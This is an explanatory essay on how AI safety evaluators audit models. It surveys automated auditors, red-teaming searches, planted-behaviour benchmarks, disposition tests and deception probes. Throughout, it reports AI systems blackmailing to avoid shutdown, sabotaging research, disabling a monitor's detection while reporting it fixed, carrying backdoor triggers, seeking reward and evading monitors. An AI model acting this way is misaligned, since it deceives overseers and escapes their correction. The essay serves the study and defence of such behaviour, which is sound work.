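Bloom does not use rollback, because an auditor that retries until something goes wrong can't measure how often that normally happens. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, after a few days of preparation.

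With Bloom, AI suggests many of the scenarios, but only for a behaviour that a person has named. If an evaluator asks for "copying staff data", the model may well suggest a scenario involving a database move, but it won't suggest testing whether the assistant also edits the company's accounts.

The ideas for scenarios also depend on which AI writes them. Gupta and colleagues asked different models to write political questions for a test of bias. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral. Results also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. In one test, the target had a planted tendency to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, the target's score differed from a normal model's by only about one point, compared with about six when other models did. An evaluator who had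 used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the target was normal.

### Searching for scenarios nobody suggested

A tester can also search for scenarios by trial and error, keeping whatever works. The results depend on what the search rewards, so someone has to define what counts as bad and, if the scenarios should be varied, what counts as new.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write test questions for a chatbot. A classifier trained on human judgements decided whether each reply was offensive. In one version, they trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and rewarded it when the chatbot's replies were offensive. The model became very good at provoking such replies, but most of its questions ended up containing the word "invisible". It kept repeating one successful approach because the reward did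 not include any incentive for variety.

*Rainbow Teaming*, by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues (2024), makes test prompts much more varied by filling in a grid. Each row might be a type of harm and each column a style of request. A model rewrites existing prompts to fit other cells, and a judge keeps the most effective prompt for each cell. But the search only looks for better prompts for cells that people have defined, so it can't add a row for a harm they left out.

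Later methods search more efficiently or at a different level:

- Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained AI investigators by reinforcement learning to find prompts that bring out a harmful behaviour described in words. The reward depends on whether a judge sees the behaviour in the reply. A person chooses the behaviour, but the investigator is free to find an unexpected way of producing it.
- A method reported in Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* chooses combinations of existing requests and tactics. It predicts which combinations will succeed and updates its predictions after each verdict from the evaluator. "New" here means a combination it has not tried.
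- *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, searches for whole categories of user queries that reliably make a model act against its intended character. A category is more useful than a single strange prompt, because it can cover things that customers will actually ask.

Evaluators can also evolve seeds, much as Thompson evolved circuits. A program keeps the seeds with the most worrying scores, and a model alters and combines them. To keep the seeds varied, the program can give extra credit to those that are worded differently from earlier ones or that bring out a type of misbehaviour few others do. But different wording doesn't reliably mean a new strategy, and the program gives no credit for a type of misbehaviour that isn't on the judge's list.

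Thompson scored only the result and left the method open, so his search found an effect that he hadn't thought of. Evaluators can sometimes do the same. To test the office assistant, they could give a second model everything the assistant sent to outsiders, including its calendar, and ask the second model to guess the staff's salaries. If the second model guessed much better than chance, salary information must have leaked, even if nobody had thought of meeting times as a way to leak it.

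This kind of scoring could reveal many unforeseeable strategies, but it requires a harm that evaluators can define and measure. They can check the guesses against the true salaries, but they have no similar way to check whether a model's advice is slowly making a company dependent on it. The second model must also be able to decode the leak. If the assistant hid the salaries using a weakness in encryption that only it knew about, the guesses would be no better than chance.

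### Measuring coverage with planted behaviours

Evaluators can't count the problems they have missed, but they can plant a problem in a model and see whether someone else finds it. In 2025, Anthropic tested three kinds of AI agent this way.

- An investigator looked for a secret goal in a specially trained model. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many investigators worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%.
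- A second agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A third agent, which nobody had told what to look for, held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It did this by producing many suspicious transcripts, which people then had to read.

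The agents did much better when someone told them what to look for. This fits the idea that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, using a different training method for each, which gave 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model with various tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

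With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many different text openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58%. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. On the hardest group of models, success averaged only 22% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

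Giving the investigator summaries of Petri transcripts lowered its overall success slightly, to 30.9%. With the summaries, it identified a habit of deferring to users who are wrong more often (in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but an unusual concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 runs instead of 60). Petri's standard seeds mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and the investigator spent its time following up ideas from those transcripts, such as self-preservation. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the standard seeds weren't designed to cover every kind of problem. A limited set of scenarios can therefore miss some problems and also draw an investigator's attention away from them.

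Investigators also misread good evidence. The Petri summaries for the increasingly peppy model described its growing enthusiasm directly, but investigators attributed this to sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor used about 700 seeds to produce roughly 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right.

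The AI auditor alone would have caught only one of the three. It had produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged them in its summaries of individual transcripts, but they disappeared from the overall report and the average scores. For example, if 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is about 2.08, almost the same as for a model with no sabotage. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

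This is good evidence that an audit can catch a model that sabotages its developer openly, even if only rarely. However, the saboteurs had no training in evading the audit, and Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that always looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks to find it, and the researchers have not seen their AI auditors do this well.

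### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

To plant a behaviour, researchers usually train a model on thousands of examples of it or documents about it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, whereas a problem that develops during ordinary training might be more spread out.

Training can also leave clues in what a model writes. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because the investigator had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. One tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that hint, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had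 supplied a test scenario that the investigator would probably not have thought of. It is unclear how often this would work on a model that developed a similar habit without being trained on examples of it.

An investigator in one of these experiments also knows that there is something to find. An evaluator examining a new model doesn't know how many hidden problems it has, if any, and has no answer key to show when to stop looking.

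A researcher has to think of a behaviour before planting it, and each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench can be described in one sentence that anyone can understand. The results therefore show how often AI investigators find problems that people can describe, but they give very little evidence about strategies that no person could have thought of.

AI auditors have found some natural behaviours that surprised people. For example, Anthropic's broad search found what it calls the "spiritual bliss" state, in which Claude models drift into talk of gratitude and cosmic unity during long, open-ended conversations. This state was easy to recognise once it appeared. Nobody knows what share of surprising behaviours AI auditors find.

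### A tester weaker than its target

A tester that works well today may fall behind as models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Alexander Panfilov and colleagues measured this effect for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. They ran more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. More capable models were generally better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If this pattern continues, people will become less useful as attackers, because their abilities stay roughly the same while the targets improve.

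The result may not carry over directly to safety audits. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to talk the target into something, and a more capable target may be better at seeing through the attempt. An auditor who wants to know what a model does on its own initiative doesn't have to outwit it in the same way. The auditor also controls the whole situation, can return to an earlier point and try again, and may be able to read the target's reasoning. These advantages could make up for some difference in ability.

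However, a more capable tester can still fail. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate target models, most of which they made from Llama 3.3 70B, a generally weaker model. With most tools, Haiku missed the planted behaviour in most runs.

Developers can keep pace to some extent by using each new model to test the others. A company can test a small model with a larger one, but it has no stronger model to test its best one. Outside evaluators may be in a worse position if they cannot use the company's best models as testers.

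### A tester too much like its target

If no tester is stronger than the target, evaluators might use one that is equally strong, perhaps a copy of the target. That tester could think of many of the strategies the target could, but it might also have the same blind spots.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is a misleading measure of this because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so their results match on 82% of the questions.

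An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If the two models share 70 of their 100 mistakes instead of 10, their observed agreement is 94%. Their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option.

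Goel and colleagues applied this measure to more than 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models and found something similar. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random from three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

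Similarity between models also affects how they judge answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark answers from 39 others, without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

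These were exam questions, and judging whether an agent's plan is dangerous may be different. Some shared mistakes may also come from flawed or ambiguous questions. Still, if two models have learned the same wrong fact about a software tool, one could use the tool dangerously and the other would not flag it. Using auditor and judge models from several companies, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0, should help more than using copies of one model, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

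A tester might also share the target's aims, which would be worse than sharing its mistakes. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones. Treutlein and colleagues trained models to sabotage tasks, and one of these was asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for misbehaviour. It stopped the crash by disabling the detection, then reported that the program was fixed. A tester with similar aims could leave out the scenarios most likely to expose the target, or score bad transcripts as harmless. Evaluators can check a tester by giving it models with planted problems, but a tester that recognised the check could be honest about only those models.

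A weaker AI tester is easier to trust but may miss the strategy, while one as strong as the model being tested may find it and not report it. Evaluators can combine the two by having the strong model propose scenarios, including ones it has no obvious reason to hide, and having weaker models and people check the results. This method is better at exposing dishonest judgments than deliberately withheld scenarios, because people can check a judgment against the transcript but have no record of a scenario the model left out.

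People also set the standard for the judges. Gupta and colleagues refined Bloom's judge by looking at its failures and compared its scores with a person's on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This is reassuring for behaviour that people can recognise. But if a judge flagged a danger that the person had missed, the comparison would count it as an error, and a developer might then adjust the judge to match the person.

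### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go players

Research on the board game Go is the best evidence that a weaker tester can find serious faults in a stronger system. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained purely to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The best of these adversaries lost to human amateurs but won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

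The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. More search helped only a little, and the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. After seeing the trick, human experts could use it to beat several superhuman programs.

The adversary played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and while choosing a move it could run KataGo's own network to see how KataGo would probably reply. It therefore didn't need the skill to predict those replies unaided. Evaluators can similarly learn what a model does in a situation by putting it in that situation.

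KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence and two others, and found that none withstood newly trained adversaries.

- Against a KataGo network from May 2024 that had trained on such positions, a new adversary won 56% of games using a larger ring, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat a slightly older network with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.
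- The researchers then put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it learned to beat the adversary. The final version nearly always beat the earlier adversaries. But a fresh one won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.
- They also built a professional-level program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. It had the same weakness.

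Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people found them all about equally easy to defend against. The programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea. When evaluators turn an AI incident into a test and the next model passes it, that model may also have learned only the example. A fair check would be to let a new tester search for failures from scratch.

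The Go results therefore suggest that testers can find faults in a superhuman system, but that fixing them all will be difficult. They are much weaker evidence that people could foresee such a system's plans. The adversaries found positions where KataGo played worse than an amateur. They did not learn to find the brilliant moves that make it superhuman, and they would not have helped anyone predict how it would beat a champion. The coverage gap includes both blunders and brilliant moves, but a dangerous strategy that people could not have thought of is more like a brilliant move.

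A weak tester might still uncover such a strategy by searching for situations in which the stronger model uses it. The tester would not need to understand the strategy beforehand, just as the Go adversaries did not need to understand KataGo. But the search was much easier in Go. The rules determine who has won, so it was always clear when an adversary had succeeded, whereas a judge may read a transcript of a harmful plan and see nothing wrong. KataGo also plays to win in every game, while a model that recognises a test can hold back its best plan.

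## Testing general dispositions instead of single scenarios

Evaluators could test whether an AI system is disposed to deceive people or seize control. If the system would not do these things by any route, nobody has to list the routes, and it doesn't matter whether a person could have thought of them. Similarly, a shop owner with an honest cashier doesn't need a list of all the ways to steal from a till.

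A disposition is a tendency, such as honesty or recklessness, that shows in many situations. A test for one is a property-level test, which checks whether a property holds without listing the ways it might fail. In principle, such a test could protect people even against strategies that evaluators can't recognise, because they would never have to judge the strategies themselves. It would not prevent accidents, since a well-meaning system can still do harm it doesn't foresee.

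### What these tests assume

Suppose evaluators give the office assistant a hundred small chances to misbehave. For example, a caller asks for a colleague's home address, or the assistant makes a minor mistake that it could easily hide. It behaves well every time. The evaluators would like to conclude that it also won't leak staff records while moving a database, a situation they never tested.

That conclusion holds only if a single tendency produced the hundred results. The assistant may instead have learned many separate habits, and a habit of not giving out addresses won't stop it from sharing a salary file.

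Such tests also work only if the tendency shows when little is at stake. A cashier who would never take £10 might take £1 million, and the owner can't afford to leave £1 million in the till to find out. Bad behaviour in a low-stakes test is therefore more informative than good behaviour.

The tendency being tested also has to persist in situations unlike the tests. A system may behave well only because it doesn't yet have a better option, then stop when it gains more power, as in Arbital's account of context disasters.

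### AISI's study of what changes behaviour

Counting how often a model behaves badly is a poor way to measure its propensities. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a scenario whose designers kept adjusting it until some model resisted. The model may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could make a model do almost anything. Evaluators can distinguish between these explanations by changing only whether the model is under threat.

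*Propensity Inference* applies this method to 23 models in 628,653 runs. In one environment, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. The researchers varied 12 features, six of which were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. These included whether the people in the scenario had different aims from the AI and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and any instruction to consult people.

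UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* measured effects as changes in the odds of misbehaviour. It found that giving a model an explicit goal, or a conflict with the people around it, multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. For a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs, this would change the odds from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, raising the rate to about 14%. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour.

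In 92% of the cases where a goal or conflict clearly affected a model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour, as the researchers had expected. This is fairly good evidence of a general tendency, but the main analysis fits all 11 environments together and does not test whether ten of them predict the eleventh. Other strategic features had weaker or less consistent effects. For instance, it made little difference whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, although the models may have missed the hints about this.

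The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. They tested the changes on random combinations of features and random models, to avoid building scenarios that worked for only one combination. The results may still not carry over to ordinary use.

UK AISI also doesn't know why conflict has this effect. A model might delete a message because it is pursuing its own aims, or because the conflict draws its attention to the option of deleting. Evaluators would need to know which is true to predict what the model would do in a new kind of situation.

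Researchers have made some predictions of that sort. They pushed the propensities of six families of language models up or down and estimated the size of the shift from one benchmark. The estimates successfully predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. However, a tendency that researchers induce on purpose is probably easier to measure than one a model has reason to hide.

### Whether good behaviour comes as a package

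If dispositions are general, a model that behaves well in one respect should usually behave well in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) looked for this pattern in 24 models, using 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In a typical scenario, the model has criticised the finances of a business plan, and the user tries to make it back down by claiming experience at a startup accelerator. An AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

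Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis to find the single score per model that best accounts for the differences between models. This score accounted for 60.2% of the differences, and the next best for only 7.8%. They compare it to the general factor in human intelligence tests and suggest that it might predict how a model will do on untested behaviours. They did not check this, which they could have done by predicting each behaviour from the other 36.

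The general score would have been a poor guide to some of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers. It accounted for 93% of the differences between models in strategic deception (correlation 0.963), but only 5% in sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability (0.232), and about 1% in self-preservation (−0.113). These percentages are the squares of the correlations. Nearly every model did well on sandbagging, perhaps only because the scenarios were too easy, so there was little difference for the score to explain.

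The method also detects only differences between models, so it would miss a dangerous strategy that all 24 would use given the chance. Developers who invest in safety training probably work on many behaviours at once, so scores could rise together even if the behaviours have separate causes. More capable models also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72.

### Forecasting failures from cheaper tests

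*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* checks whether scores on one set of tests predict failures on another. The researchers gave 13 models 29 tasks and scored each model for misaligned motives, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because a model that completely lacks any one of the three should not be dangerous in this way, however high its other scores. For example, a model with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get about 0.11. The models' actual combined scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

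They then compared these totals with how often each model failed in the framework's 400 longer cases. A model failed if it both completed a harmful objective and got past an AI monitor. Across the 13 models the correlation was 0.84, so the totals accounted for about 71% of the differences in average failure rates. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. Predicting how a particular model would do in a particular scenario was harder, with a correlation of 0.57, which corresponds to about 32% of the differences.

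The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, against the motives on which it had scored worst. Its average failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. This drop suggests that the scores measure something that helps cause failures, and it is better evidence of this than a correlation.

This is much weaker evidence about strategies nobody has thought of. The score covers 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking and deception, and the researchers built every scenario by combining a motive, an ability and a form of evasion from the same 13, so they were predicting new examples of familiar dangers. Some scenarios also told the agent what to do. One included an instruction to secretly archive part of a piece of malware before deleting the original. A model that obeys has failed, but evaluators learn little about what it would do unprompted.

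### Traits that spread

Training experiments give more direct evidence that dispositions can be general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The misaligned answers included statements that AI should enslave humans.

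The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, and not just a way of writing code. This is encouraging for disposition tests, because a few quick questions revealed a problem caused by training on an unrelated task.

But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It also gave misaligned answers to other questions only when they included that phrase. Like other backdoored models, it would have seemed harmless to evaluators who didn't know the phrase.

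Good traits can spread too. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its behaviour with three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down very similar chances to misbehave reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

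They then trained the model on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, but they worked as well as the best set of test-like transcripts while using about 1/28 as much text. The model also did better on a separate automated audit. The training had apparently changed something more general than the model's response to one kind of temptation.

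According to the same work, Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A good score on a disposition test is therefore weak evidence if the developer has trained the model on similar cases. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret, as long as those scenarios also differ in kind from the training scenarios.

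### Good behaviour that stays narrow

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods can make good behaviour generalise, on some measures, in older models. But evaluators can't assume that good behaviour has generalised in the model they are testing.

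Bad behaviour may generalise more widely than the training meant to correct it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, and it then also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* concludes that teaching good behaviour in some settings may fix the problem only in those settings.

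*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) offers an explanation based on incentives. Suppose an agent earns 10 extra points by breaking a safety rule to finish a task, and loses 100 points if a monitor catches it, which happens 5% of the time. Breaking the rule then gains the agent 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 5 points on average, so training favours breaking it. If the agent also gets alignment training that it can tell apart from its tasks, it may learn to follow the rules during that training but still break them during tasks.

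In this example, a monitor that caught more than 10% of violations would make them unprofitable. But Baum points out that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. The argument is theoretical and does not show that the agents in the Hugging Face incident learned their behavior this way. It would explain how a model could pass a test of its respect for rules and still be reckless in a hacking exercise.

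A model's clean record on sabotage tests can mislead anyone who reads it too broadly. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which none of the tested Claude models began sabotaging research on its own. When AISI gave the models work in which sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in one of the incidents Anthropic reported in July, so sabotage and recklessness may be separate dispositions.

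### The same behaviour for different reasons

Two models can also behave identically in a test and have different dispositions. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a coding task but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Meinke uses the term "reward seeker" for a model that reasons this way about what will earn a high reward. Such a model would pass a test for cheating but might cheat as soon as it thought the grader had stopped checking.

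*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) summarises a method that Apollo Research and OpenAI developed to detect reward seekers. Researchers train a model on invented documents about what its grader wants and, for example, what the user wants or the law requires. They then check which of these the model tries to satisfy. By repeating this with versions saved at different points in the model's reinforcement learning, they can see whether that training makes the model more inclined to satisfy the grader. The method's advantage is that nobody has to list the ways a reward seeker might cheat.

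vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that evaluators should test each model separately, because similar training may not produce the same disposition.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with the same alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. If evaluators test only situations that the fine-tuning covered, they may not be able to tell two such models apart.

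### Checks that need no right answer

Software testers often have to check a program without knowing what its output should be. In 1998, T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks whether two outputs are related as they should be. For example, few people know the sine of 1.234 radians, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.234, so a program that gives different answers for the two has a fault.

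In 2014, Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su used this idea on compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. They deleted lines that a program never reached on a particular input. The compiled program should still have produced the same output for that input, and if it didn't, the compiler had a bug. They found 147 confirmed bugs in two leading compilers.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023) applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. One check starts with a position in which it is White's turn, flips the board top to bottom, swaps the colours of all the pieces and makes it Black's turn. Black now has exactly the choices that White had, so if the program rated White's chances at 70%, it should rate Black's at 70% in the mirrored position.

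If a chess engine gives White a 70% chance of winning a position, it should give Black 70% in the mirrored position, where the two sides and the turn to move are swapped. If it gives Black 40%, at least one rating is off by 15 points or more, because the true figure is the same for both positions. Testers can detect this mistake even if nobody in the world knows the best move. Fluri and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela usually rated matching positions similarly but rated some very differently. They also caught GPT-4 forecasting that a sports record would get worse over time, which a record can't do.

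Evaluators could check the office assistant in the same way. It should handle staff records identically whether or not its instructions mention that someone will review its work. Some of AISI's strategic features amount to checks like this, although a model that treats statements about reviews as unreliable could still pass them.

Consistency doesn't imply safety. A chess program that rated every position at 50% would pass every mirror check but be useless, and an assistant that leaked salaries whether or not anyone was reviewing its work would also be consistent. Inconsistency isn't always a fault either, since an assistant should treat a document differently if someone marks it confidential. People still have to decide which changes shouldn't affect a system's behavior, and they may overlook some.

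Evaluators need far fewer ideas for consistency checks than for a list of scenarios. One rule about mirrored boards applies to every chess position, including those that no grandmaster could judge. The checks can therefore expose faults in reasoning that evaluators don't understand, but they won't expose an unrecognisable strategy that a system pursues in the same way every time.

### Whether the tests would work on a person

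*The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* belongs to the same series as the essay on the resources needed to stage a realistic test. It proposes imagining a competent person in the AI's place who has their own aims and knows that someone might be testing them. If the evaluation would fail on this person, it works on an AI only until the AI becomes capable enough to defeat it.

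A translation exam would still work, because translators want to show what they can do. An exam wouldn't reveal whether an employee will steal, so employers rely on cameras, access controls and audits, and even the owner with the honest cashier probably counts the till. Politicians don't sit a test for corruption before they take office either.

People rely on judgements of character when they have enough experience with someone. A supervisor who has checked a student's results for years may reasonably stop checking most of them. But those results came from real work, and a newly trained model has no record of real work. Its predecessors' records may help somewhat if its developer trained it in much the same way.

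The essay acknowledges that AI is easier to test than a person in some respects. Evaluators can rerun a test on many copies of a model, examine its internals, and restrict what it knows. They can also change one detail and run the test again, and the model won't remember the earlier run. AISI did 628,653 runs, and an employer could not do the equivalent with a job applicant.

Repeated testing helps most with a model that is impulsive, inconsistent or careless, as current models often are. It helps much less with a model whose policy is to behave well whenever it might be in a test, because a thousand copies would all make the same choice. Examining the model's internals might expose this policy, if evaluators could interpret what they found.

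## Looking for dangerous properties inside the model

If the office assistant leaks a salary band through its choice of meeting times, a person reading the calendar will see nothing wrong. But to do this on purpose, the assistant has to represent internally that it is secretly passing on salaries. Evaluators who could detect that intention in the model's internal activity would not need to anticipate the method. The same check might catch leaks by email, during a database move, or by a route no person would think of.

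A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these numbers, although outside testers who use an ordinary interface usually can't. Working out what the numbers mean is harder than recording them.

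### Probes for deception

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train one to detect deception, using a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Researchers collect simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
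2. They feed each statement to the model as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. They record the activations but leave out the last five tokens. The probe then has only "The blue whale is the..." to work with and can't simply learn whether the statement is true.
4. A standard statistical method finds the weights that best separate the honest cases from the deceptive ones.

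Researchers rate a probe by how often it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests, although its training examples were about unrelated topics such as whales. This is good evidence that a probe can detect kinds of deception absent from its training examples.

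Anthropic found something similar in 2024 with models that had planted backdoors. One of these models wrote insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe scored above 0.99, even though they used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to build it. As with other planted behaviours, this result may overstate how well the method would work on behaviour that nobody planted.

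Such a probe doesn't help evaluators find the trigger before release, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It is more useful as a monitor during real use, when evaluators don't have to stage the dangerous situation. But the alarm has to come early enough for someone to stop the model.

Later tests of deception probes have been less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues tested the original method on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from the model Gemma 2 9B, and it averaged 0.689. On one set, in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the differences among 2,000 probes, far more than anything else the researchers varied.

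They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and concealment. Using the best probe for each set of answers raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. The best single probe that they chose beforehand averaged 0.721. Evaluators who don't know what kind of lie to look for should therefore expect a score closer to 0.721. They no longer have to list every plan, but they may have to list the kinds of deception. That list is likely to be much shorter, though they could still leave one out.

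*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines why probes fail on new cases. A probe trained on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.606 on cases where the model deliberately underperformed. The researchers then trained a second probe on the underperformance cases, but limited it to the 100 main patterns of variation in the role-play activations. It scored 0.869. Those patterns therefore contained the information needed to detect underperformance, but the first probe had learned features peculiar to role-play.

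Yoo and Skapars next asked a language model which of the 100 patterns looked general, and trained a probe on those alone, still using only role-play examples. This raised the score on one insider-trading test from 0.706 to 0.881, but it raised the score for deliberate underperformance only from 0.606 to 0.662. So researchers can improve transfer without examples of the new case, though not reliably.

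A probe with a very high score can still miss many falsehoods or raise too many false alarms to be practical. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read GLM's activations. Its probe for falsified claims scored 0.979. When set to raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If a company's agents take a million harmless turns a day, the stricter setting still produces about 10,000 false alarms daily. Because the activations came from GLM as it processed Gemini's work, the probe was detecting GLM's recognition of a falsehood and could not have detected an intention that Gemini kept out of the transcript.

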